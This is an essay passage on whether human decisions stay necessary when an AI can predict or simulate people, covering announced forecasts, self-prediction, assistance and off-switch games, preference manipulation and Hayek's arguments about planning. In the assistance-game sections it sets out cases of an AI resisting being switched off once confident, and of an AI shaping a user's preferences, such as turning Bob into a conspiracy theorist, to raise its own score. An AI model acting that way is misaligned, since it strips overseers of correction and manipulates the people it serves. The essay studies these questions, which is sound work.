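Most people are less likely than Dorst's device to do the opposite of what is predicted. Let p be the announced probability that Ana will choose medicine, and f(p) her actual probability of choosing it after she hears the forecast. The forecast is right if f(p) = p. If Ana always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast, then f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so neither forecast is right.

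Suppose instead that she only leans away from what she hears:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

| Forecast Ana hears | Her actual chance of choosing medicine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

A forecast p is still correct after Ana hears it only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. The AI can also find this figure by repeatedly revising its forecast before announcing it. Suppose Ana's chance would be 0.8 if she heard no forecast. Announcing 0.8 would lower it to 0.42, announcing 0.42 would make it 0.648, and announcing 0.648 would make it about 0.51. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one, so the forecasts converge on 0.5625.

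An announced forecast can therefore be right about a person who resists it, but it may also have changed what it forecasts. Ana's chance of choosing medicine was 0.8 before the AI announced its forecast and 0.5625 afterwards, so the forecast's accuracy does not show that it had no effect on her. A version of MacKay's point also still holds, because the 0.5625 figure is right only if Ana hears the forecast and reacts in this way. If she ignored it, her chance would still be 0.8.

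The social scientist Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning in 1954 to argue that pollsters could, in principle, publish a correct election forecast even though voters would react to it. Let p now be a candidate's forecast share of the vote and f(p) her actual share after publication. If the forecast is 0, the actual share can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the actual share can't be higher. So if f(p) changes without jumps as p rises from 0 to 1, it must equal p for some value of p. This is a simple case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

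Scriven objects that voters' reactions may change abruptly at 50 per cent, where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose a candidate gets 55 per cent of the vote if the published forecast puts her at half or less, but only 45 per cent if it puts her higher, because some supporters want her to do well without winning. Then no published forecast of her share can be right. Scriven also notes that one determined voter who knew how the pollsters had reached their figure could make an exact forecast wrong.

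At the other extreme, Ana might do whatever the AI predicts, so that f(p) = p and every forecast is right. A perfect record of announced forecasts could therefore mean that the AI understands people, or just that people do what it announces.

### Predicting your own choice while making it

Ana might also try to forecast her own decision. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Levi's phrase for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction." A weaker version rules out only certainty, meaning probabilities of 0 and 1. Both versions usually apply only to the choice being made now, so Ana could still estimate how likely she would be to drop out of medical school in her third year.

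Spohn's argument measures probabilities by bets. If you would pay at most 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, you treat rain as 45 per cent likely. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains why Spohn thinks this fails for one's own options. Suppose Ana values medicine at 50 and engineering at 60, in the same units as money. One bet costs 90 and pays 105 if she chooses medicine. She should take it, because the gain of 15 would raise the value of choosing medicine to 65, above engineering. Another bet costs 10 and pays 15 if she chooses medicine. She should refuse it, because the gain of 5 would raise medicine only to 55. But accepting the first bet suggests that she thinks medicine at least 86 per cent likely, and refusing the second suggests at most 67 per cent, so no single probability fits both decisions.

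The obvious weakness is that the bets pay Ana to choose medicine, so they change what they are supposed to measure. Rabinowicz suggests that probabilities and bets may be linked so loosely that some probabilities never show up in bets. The decision theorist James Joyce also blames a faulty way of measuring belief, and considers beliefs about one's own actions essential to agency. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, asks you to imagine choosing between red and white wine at dinner. You may already have some idea how likely you are to choose red, and he denies that it becomes irrational to keep that estimate once you start thinking about the choice. According to Vavova, he also argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

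Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that he and Spohn never called such bets incoherent without further assumptions. Both hold that probabilities for one's own options don help one decide. Liu and Price instead defend the thesis by appealing to *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, when Ana asks herself whether she will choose medicine, she soon starts thinking about whether medicine is the better choice.

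That is often true, but Ana can also get a forecast from someone else. Hieronymi describes a person whose best friend is sure that the person will adopt a child. The person trusts the friend and believes the prediction, but hasn't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects them to. As they come to see those reasons, they may become surer that the friend was right. Fink thinks people stop deliberating whenever they have the answer consciously in mind, and can start again once their attention moves elsewhere. Hieronymi's account seems closer to ordinary life, where people often know how they will decide some time before they feel ready to decide.

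Most of this argument is about whether Ana can assign a probability to her own choice, and much less is about whether that probability could replace her decision. Levi thinks it plays no useful role in deciding, and Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, agrees that it doesn't help to justify the choice. If the AI tells Ana there is a 90 per cent chance that she will choose medicine, she may learn something about herself, but the prediction isn't a reason to become a doctor. She might reasonably ask why the AI expects this, and some of its reasons could also be reasons for her to choose medicine.

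### Acting under the idea of freedom

Immanuel Kant argued more generally in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". On this view, Ana has to treat her decision as hers to make while she is making it, whatever its true causes. Kant also thought that people can regard an action both as a natural event with earlier causes and as something a person does freely. Later philosophers turned this into a theory of two standpoints, one for predicting and one for deciding.

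Hieronymi thinks the theory goes too far, because good decisions often rely on predictions about oneself. A whistle-blower, for example, may go ahead partly because they are confident their resolve will hold. To decide, Ana has to treat the future as open in the sense that it depends on what she decides, but she doesn't have to treat it as uncertain. This leaves a modest but solid version of Kant's claim. If Ana believed the AI's forecast and simply waited for it to come true, she would never make the decision the AI had predicted.

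So from her own point of view, Ana still has to decide, however good the AI's forecasts are. But other people may not need her decision. With a reliable forecast, the medical school could reserve her a place and her parents could start looking for a flat near the hospital. The AI could even enrol her before she had made up her mind, though she would still have to decide whether to turn up. Other people would need to wait for her decision only if they could learn something from it that was missing from the forecast.

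## Human choices as information for an AI system

A person's decision can add information to a forecast if it shows what the person wants. Researchers who study AI assistants have modeled this mathematically, with an AI that pursues a person's preferences without knowing them and learns about them from what the person does. The value of each human choice can then be calculated. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows at first. The human therefore has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn more. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*.

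For years, researchers studying AI assistants that infer people's goals from their actions used only tiny examples, with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the player might have any of more than 10^400 designs in mind. A simulated player finished 71 per cent of the house in about 200 actions alone, and 80 per cent in 158 with the assistant. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

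Developers have trained most chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this can reward answers that fool the rater, and that it gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant. An assistance game instead rewards the assistant for achieving what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

### When it pays to ask

Suppose the AI can sign Ana up for a six-month hospital placement. This is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −8 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks, she judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Let p be the AI's probability that she wants the placement. Signing her up without asking is then worth

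10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

on average, and leaving the decision to her is worth

0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 8(1 − p) = 9.8p − 0.8.

| Probability that Ana wants the placement | The AI signs her up without asking | Ana decides, and is right 90% of the time | Ana decides, and is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 5.08 | 6 |
| 88% | 7.84 | 7.82 | 8.8 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 8.51 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 8.90 | 9.9 |

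At 60 per cent, asking Ana raises the expected result by 2.28. This is the *value of information* in her answer, meaning how much better the decision is expected to turn out if the AI learns the answer first. At 95 per cent, leaving the decision to her lowers the expected result by 0.59. The two options are equal at 7.2/8.2, or about 88 per cent. (Below about 8 per cent, the AI does best to drop the idea without asking.)

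If the AI starts out more than 88 per cent sure that the placement is good for Ana, it will still expect signing her up to benefit her after she says no. At 95 per cent, for example, her refusal lowers the probability only to about 68 per cent, and signing her up is still worth 4.2 on average. An AI free to ignore her answer would therefore neither gain nor lose by asking, so the loss of 0.59 comes from doing what she says.

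If Ana never made mistakes, leaving the decision to her would never be worse than acting without her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the human is perfectly rational, letting the human decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In Ana's case, it falls from 3.2 at 60 per cent certainty to 0.4 at 95 per cent and zero at 100 per cent. If the human makes mistakes, the advantage can become negative. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

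### What is left once the AI has learned

The assistance model began as an argument for AI that defers to people, but it also gives the spectator view some of its best support. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to work out what the person wants. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's assumptions about people are correct, the second robot does better on average. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway.

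An AI system could learn a person's goal quickly from their choices. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a single human action is enough for a robot to identify the person's goal. Several actions may be equally good for the task, and the person picks the one that reveals the goal to a robot that expects actions to be chosen this way.

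Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, call the general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Even before then, it has a reason to resist being switched off if it expects to serve people's preferences better by watching them for another year than by letting them switch it off now.

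Defenders of the model can answer that such an AI would be right to resist, provided it really was learning what people want. That is a fair answer about results, but it concedes that people's choices would no longer be needed. What Ana wants would still determine what happened, but the AI wouldn't need her choices because it would already know what it could learn from them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies versions of the game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It proves that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make every decision alone without any loss. The step from S1 to S2 needs the assumption that the AI knows this much.

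When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best arrangement is often a mixture. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files and only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has found suits the old system or the new one. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
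|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. She and the AI do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs old-system code without asking, because the worst that can happen is a harmless failure, and asks only about new-system code, which might crash her computer. Garber and colleagues show that telling an AI less can make it defer less often, so withholding information is not a reliable way to keep it deferential.

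### If the AI is wrong about people

An AI may be overconfident. Suppose that when it is 95 per cent sure Ana wants something, it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Acting alone is then worth 6.4 on average, and leaving the decision to her is worth 7.04. The AI should have asked her, even though it calculated that acting alone was better.

Overconfidence is a mild case, because the AI at least considers the right question. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between the institute and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. It could learn a great deal from people about colours without ever considering that they might not want the paperclips.

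Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. When their robot's model of people left out some of the things people care about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. When the model included irrelevant factors, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that followed orders. They also devised a check for robots that use one simple learning method. After a single order, the action such a robot judges best should nearly always be the one it was ordered to take. If it often isn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should go back to obeying. In simulations where the model had gaps, a robot that spent its first ten orders on this check did better than one that didn't check.

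According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when people make mistakes, an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that uncertainty may not be enough, because an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

This makes a good case for keeping human vetoes over present-day AI. But an AI with a wrong and confident picture of Ana has no reason to consult her, so people have to impose the veto as a rule. The case also weakens as AI systems get better at detecting their own errors, and it would have little force for a superintelligence that really understood people.

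### What behaviour cannot reveal

Some of the difficulty might remain even if the AI could predict Ana perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from an observer that already knows everything a person would do in every situation. To learn what the person wants, it has to divide this behaviour into two parts, a set of preferences and a way of acting on them. Suppose Ana applies to medical school, studies hard and turns down an engineering job. Her behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

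- She wants to be a doctor and is fairly good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid being a doctor and is equally good at defeating her own aims.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts from habit.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake.

More observation can't decide between these descriptions, because they all predict the same actions. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each theory, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. The second description is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both parts. The last two are probably simpler than the first, because they don't have to list which mistakes people make and how serious they are. To prefer the first, the observer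 needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*.

The 90 per cent figure in Ana's example is such an assumption. If she were right only 10 per cent of the time, her "no" would be good evidence that she wanted the placement. The AI can't tell from her answers alone which figure is correct.

This result rules out an AI that learns what people want purely by watching them. It doesn't show that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. An AI trained on human writing could copy those assumptions, but where people disagree, it would have to choose whose to use. One study they cite found that Indians and Americans explained the same behaviour in systematically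 different ways, and another found that people's stated values changed with the order of the questions.

So someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, and at present only people can do so with any authority. That supports human agency in general, but it does much less for Ana's. The people who built the AI could settle the assumptions once, and any further choices she made would just be more behaviour for the AI to interpret. (*Uncertain* may also be the wrong word for the AI's position, since, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, not knowing which preferences someone has differs from not knowing whether they have settled preferences at all.)

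### Preferences that change

The calculations so far treat what Ana wants as fixed. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that she changes her mind about hospital work, either way. An AI that is 95 per cent sure today will be only 86 per cent sure next year, since 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. That is below the threshold of 88 per cent, so it is worth asking her again. Changing preferences therefore give the necessity view a reason it lacked for why the need for human choices might recur.

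This reason is weaker than it looks, because the AI could notice the change in other ways. If Ana starts complaining about night shifts in messages to her friends, the AI may know she has changed her mind before she decides anything. The AI may also have caused the change itself.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If the developers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified at the start to learn that this would happen.

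In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100. If the AI judges each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it accepts the initial loss and turns him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has more than two steps to plan for. Counting only his original preferences would protect Bob, but it would hold other people to preferences that are bad for them. A therapy chatbot built that way would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user might otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI often did nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because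 people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

The AI has the same incentive in Ana's case. When she is 60 per cent likely to want the placement, the AI does best by asking her, with an expected score of 5.08. If it could make her 95 per cent likely to want the placement, it could sign her up without asking and expect 9.1. An AI that scores itself by what she wants in the end therefore gains more by shaping her preferences than by learning them. It could still learn what she wanted from her later choices, but they would be poor evidence of what she would have wanted without its influence.

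### Whether a helpful AI wears agency away

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI built to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, because simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. People might not notice, since they can still feel in control after they have lost real control.

In a simulation illustrating the argument, a person chooses repeatedly among four options with the same average reward. When only random influences change how much the person values each option, the person keeps choosing all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add a truthful AI that has access to the person's values, recommends whichever option looks best, and makes that option slightly more attractive. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing a single option.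 An AI with access to only the person's initial values has the same effect, but more slowly.

The simulation usefully warns that small influences can add up when they all push the same way, whereas random influences tend to cancel out. But it assumes much of what it is meant to show, because every recommendation makes an option more attractive and nothing makes the person bored, suspicious or curious about the alternatives. Measuring how far real assistants narrow people's choices would require experiments with people.

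Mitelut and colleagues also propose a "Turing-like test" for agency, in which an AI tries to predict a person's future choices. They suggest that above some level of accuracy, for example 30 per cent, the AI could be said to pre-empt the person's agency. They cite brain-imaging studies as evidence that such predictions may become possible. In these studies, researchers predicted simple choices, such as which hand would press a button, several seconds in advance and more accurately than chance.

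The suggested threshold can't be right in general, because a coin toss would predict Ana's choice between medicine and engineering half the time. A higher threshold wouldn't fix the test, because predictable people can still act freely. The test would be better at detecting the danger that an AI could steer Ana than at detecting a loss of freedom, since predicting her accurately makes it easier to steer her.

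One proposal is to give AI a separate goal of preserving agency. The AI would estimate how an action affects the goals that remain open to everyone concerned. It would penalize each loss, possibly so heavily that no other benefit could outweigh it. Since nobody could calculate this for everyone, the suggested starting point is the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that agency doesn't need separate treatment, because people want to have several good options and to choose among them by their own reasoning, and an AI that learned human values would learn this too. In Ana's example, even if the AI were completely certain that she wanted the placement, leaving the decision to her would lower the average result by only 1 point, from 10 to 9. If making the decision herself were worth more than 1 point to her, an AI that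 knew this would always leave it to her.

That is a good answer to fully updated deference because it doesn't depend on the AI remaining uncertain. The reply in the thread was that human values are flexible, and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shift. If Ana got used to having things decided for her, she might come to value making her own decisions at only half a point. The AI would learn that too, and would stop asking her whenever it was more than about 94 per cent sure.

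## Knowledge that does not exist until people choose

An AI that stopped asking Ana what she wants would rely on already knowing the answer, which assumes an answer exists. Some economists think it often doesn't yet, because people work out what things are worth to them by buying, selling and competing. If so, N1 holds for a large part of what a society knows. N2 might hold too, since the people choosing are the ones whose wants are in question.

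These economists developed the idea during the *socialist calculation debate*, an argument over whether a government could plan an entire economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real market prices, so planners could not tell efficient production from wasteful production. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could reach a good allocation by trial and error, correcting shortages and surpluses. Lange later added that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for AI developers, recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for the Soviet economy in 1962. The authorities balked at the cost, which would be more than a trillion dollars in today's money.

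### Two readings of Hayek

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the most influential argument against central planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge consists of local facts that soon change. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A planner can't get these facts from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why.

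On this reading, people matter because they hold scattered facts. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all this information could reach the same result. A superintelligence with enough sensors, messages and sales records might come close, and people's choices would then be one of several sources of data.

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek went further and argued that people find out only through competition which goods are scarce, how valuable they are, and even which things are goods at all. Economists usually start from a given quantity of scarce goods. If anyone already knew what competition reveals, competing would be a waste of effort, just as it would make no sense to hold a race or award a poetry prize if everyone knew who would win.

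The race also shows that "discovery" is ambiguous. A race can reveal who was already the fastest, but it also produces a winner, and there was no winner before the race. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) similarly separates two roles that Hayek gave to competition: using knowledge that people already have, and creating new knowledge through innovation. Only creating new knowledge supports N1 in a way that better data collection couldn't undermine.

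Hayek leaned towards the second without ruling out an all-knowing planner. In the same lecture, he granted that a fully informed mind could pick any combination of goods the economy could produce. He also wrote that an economy would produce more if someone could enter into a central computer everything that anyone knew or could find out. He objected that nobody knew how to do this, but that objection is harder to rely on now than it was in 1968.

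Hayek also saw why the question is hard to test. If nobody knows in advance what competition will turn up, nobody can check whether it turned up everything worth finding. An observer who knew all the facts could check this in an artificial market, but Hayek thought the result would hardly be worth the cost. Economists have run such markets anyway, and Smith (2015), in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’*, looks back on auction experiments since the 1960s. In the classic design, the experimenter tells each participant privately what the goods are worth to them, so the experiment can show that trading brings these scattered values together, but not that it creates new ones.

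### Buchanan's omniscient designer

James Buchanan, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that even friends of the market conceded too much when they compared its results to the work of an all-knowing designer. His short note of 1982, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, can be set out in four premises:

- B1: A market's order, meaning who ends up with what, exists only as the outcome of people's trades.
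- B2: People do not bring complete preferences to the market. They form them in the course of choosing.
- B3: So they do not know what they will choose until they start trading.
- B4: If people have free will, nobody else can know it either.

It follows that even an omniscient designer could not know the order beforehand.

B2 is plausible for some purchases but not others. Someone who has bought the same milk every week for ten years already has a settled preference before shopping, while someone buying a first house usually does not. B3 is plausible wherever B2 is, although people sometimes know how their own tastes will develop.

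The problem is B4, because someone else might know what a person will choose even if that person doesn't. To get from B3 to his conclusion, Buchanan adds that the designer could know only if we "preclude individual freedom of will", so he assumes that a free choice must be unpredictable. But people can freely help a neighbour repair a shed, exactly as everyone expected. And if free choices were unpredictable in principle, the designer could not foresee even the choices of people with settled tastes, so B2 and B3 would be unnecessary.

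Mario Rizzo, replying alongside Buchanan in the *Reader's Forum* of the journal *Literature of Liberty*, gave a different reason. If earlier conditions fully determined the order that emerges, he argued, time would add nothing, and the order should have existed from the first day. But a process can have a fixed outcome and still need time to reach it. Arithmetic determines the ten-millionth digit of pi, but nobody knew that digit until someone calculated it. Similarly, a designer might have no faster way to learn a market's outcome than to work through everyone's choices in order.

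Buchanan's note makes another claim that still holds after these points. Because he defines the order by the process that produces it, a planner who handed out exactly the same goods by decree would have copied the distribution but not the order. Whether that matters depends on whether one judges a society by its outcomes or by the process that led to them, and a defender of S3 will say that only outcomes count.

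*The Market as a Creative Process*, which Buchanan wrote with Viktor Vanberg in 1991, threatens the spectator argument more directly. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4037* (2022), they write that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything", because there is no independently defined objective to score it by. The arithmetic behind S2 needs such an objective, the V in V(a). But economists of the Austrian school, to which Mises and Hayek belonged, split over this defence, as Vaughn describes. If undetermined choices create the future, a market has no particular balance of supply and demand to move towards, which makes it harder to claim that markets coordinate people well.

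### A piano for sale

A small example shows what a planner could and couldn't know. Ana has inherited a piano, and Tomás, a music teacher, comes to see it. Neither has a price in mind. Tomás will pay up to €600 if Ana plays the piano for him, and up to €400 otherwise. Ana will accept as little as €300 if he tells her about the children he teaches, but no less than €500 otherwise. The table gives the gap between his highest price and her lowest, which is the total gain from a sale.

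| | Ana plays the piano | Ana doesn't play |
|---|---|---|
| Tomás mentions his pupils | €300 | €100 |
| Tomás doesn't mention them | €100 | −€100, so no sale |

A planner who sent both of them a questionnaire the day before would learn nothing useful, because neither would know yet what the piano was worth to them.

Suppose the planner understands them well enough to fill in the whole table but can't tell what they will say to each other. If the four conversations are equally likely, it knows a sale has a 75 per cent chance. Moving the piano to Tomás without a meeting would gain €100 on average. Letting them talk would gain €125, because in the fourth case they would part without a deal. The meeting is worth €25 more than the planner's best order, even though the planner knows more about their psychology than they do.

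A planner that could also predict the conversation would lose this reason to wait. Suppose it foresees that Ana will play and he will mention his pupils, and that she would then accept €300 for the piano. It skips the meeting, sends a van and pays her €450, so by its forecast she gains €150. The forecast is correct about what she would accept after hearing about the children. But because the planner skipped the meeting, she hasn't heard about them, and the same sale may look like a loss to her.

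Buchanan's claim about omniscience fails here, but B2 still matters because Ana does not yet have the value she would have formed. The planner could repair the damage by telling her about the pupils, but she would then have to listen and make up her mind. The example therefore supports a narrow form of N2, in which Ana has to make up her mind but needn't bargain or take part in any other market transaction.

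### AI and local knowledge

AI companies draw opposite lessons from Hayek. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the industry was "building a brain for the world". According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), another AI company, Thinking Machines, cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem.

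*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each manager knows things about the neighbourhood, and a café is productive only when that knowledge is used. Owners have more to gain from extra effort, so it matters who owns the cafés. If the managers can't pass their knowledge on, they should own the cafés. This is a formal version of Hayek's view that the person on the spot should decide.

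Cameras, transcripts and sales records increasingly allow AI to turn such knowledge into data, which headquarters can own along with the cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be more productive if

λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever joint direction raises the value of extra effort by more than 60 per cent.

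The second part of the argument concerns attention. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow ten of them, but only about 1.2 if an AI can follow all 100. (Central ownership may also win below these thresholds, if headquarters' own effort matters enough.)

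Retailers began centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to take the trend much further, but they do not predict a fully planned economy. They say AI may struggle with rare situations and unusual tastes, and people may insist on human judges or therapists whatever the cost. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow the other way. Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains, and an independent restaurant owner with a good AI might no longer need the chain. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

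The two readings of Hayek diverge at that leap. The model addresses Hayek's 1945 worry about knowledge that people have but can't pass on. It includes some new knowledge, because managers can work to learn local tastes, and central ownership gives them less reason to do so. (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a similar loss for society as a whole.) But the café model has no rival cafés, and no customers who find out what they like by trying a new one.

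The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a related objection in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, aimed at people who hoped that AI would make socialism efficient. He wrote that Hayek's argument is as much about how information is created as how it is used. He also warned that a planner can use information to harm people. Stalin had enough information when he starved millions of Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as he could. A planner that knew everything about Ana's piano would still need a reason to care whether she was better off. Acemoglu also doubts that markets will stay decentralised by themselves when a few companies control the leading AI models. He concludes that protecting decentralisation may take more regulation, which Hayek's admirers usually oppose.

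### Simulating the market

If knowledge arises through trial and error, a planner might run the trials inside a computer. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* describes how Lange's scheme could work this way. An AI would propose a plan, predict the resulting shortages and surpluses, adjust the plan and repeat, hundreds of times a second. Only the final version would reach real factories. In another scheme, by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, workers receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them on whatever they like. Planners adjust production in response to these purchases, so even this scheme relies on real people choosing what to buy.

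Martinelli argues that no such scheme could replace a market, however good the AI, because markets need *proactive* agents, who set goals not already present in their situation. A chess program is only *reactive*, because somebody gave it its goal, even though it finds its own way there. An entrepreneur who decides to import copper makes traffic in the Suez Canal relevant to the business by an act of will. On this account, AI systems always get their goals from developers, users or training data, so an economy planned by AI would have no entrepreneurs.

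This argument has two weaknesses. First, Martinelli also writes that an entrepreneur's general aim is profit, and that goals such as importing copper are stand-ins the entrepreneur invents along the way. An AI told to make a profit and left to choose its own methods could invent such goals too. Second, he assumes in a footnote that nobody can build an AI with human-like general intelligence, but the question of what happens after AI surpasses human intelligence assumes that somebody can.

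The Cosmos Institute essay, which responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, focuses more on what a simulation would have to contain than on what AI can't be. Its best example is the Walkman. Before Sony launched it in 1979, the company's surveys consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and overruled his colleagues. According to the essay, no amount of data about what customers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

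Although the surveys failed, Morita correctly guessed from observation a preference that hardly anyone had yet. A machine that watched beaches more closely than he did might have made the same guess. But Morita could not find out whether he was right until people bought the product. The story is therefore weak evidence that only humans can have such ideas, but good evidence that customers' choices are needed to test them.

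The essay also argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who would replace markets, because an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses only their own capital, while a society that dismantled its price system could not easily restore it. This is sensible advice for a government, but it leaves open what a superintelligence could work out.

### If a simulation is good enough

Suppose an AI could simulate Ana and Tomás so accurately that it always got the right price for the piano. It might do this in one of two ways.

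It might take a shortcut. From a million earlier sales, it might learn that people like Tomás pay about €450 for pianos like this one, without representing anything he would think or feel. In that case nobody has chosen anything on this occasion, although the million sales behind the estimate were real choices. Shortcuts of this kind should work well for milk and badly for the first Walkman, which had no earlier sales to learn from. *Economics for a creative world* makes the general point that real novelty is incompatible with a fixed space of possibilities, and a model that lists every product in advance has no column for the one somebody is about to invent. (A simulation that contained inventors might add the column itself.)

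Or the AI might simulate the conversation step by step, with a copy of Ana who hears about the pupils, thinks of her grandmother and lowers her price. The copy then makes the choice, and the result depends on it judging as Ana would. As Nesov argued, a process that skipped her way of deciding would give somebody else's answer. N1 still holds, and so does the claim that human ways of judging are indispensable. But this doesn't show that the living Ana is needed, because the AI can consult her copy while the movers are on their way. If the copy counts as Ana, the necessity argument shows only that the copy must choose. If it doesn't, N2 is false for this sale.

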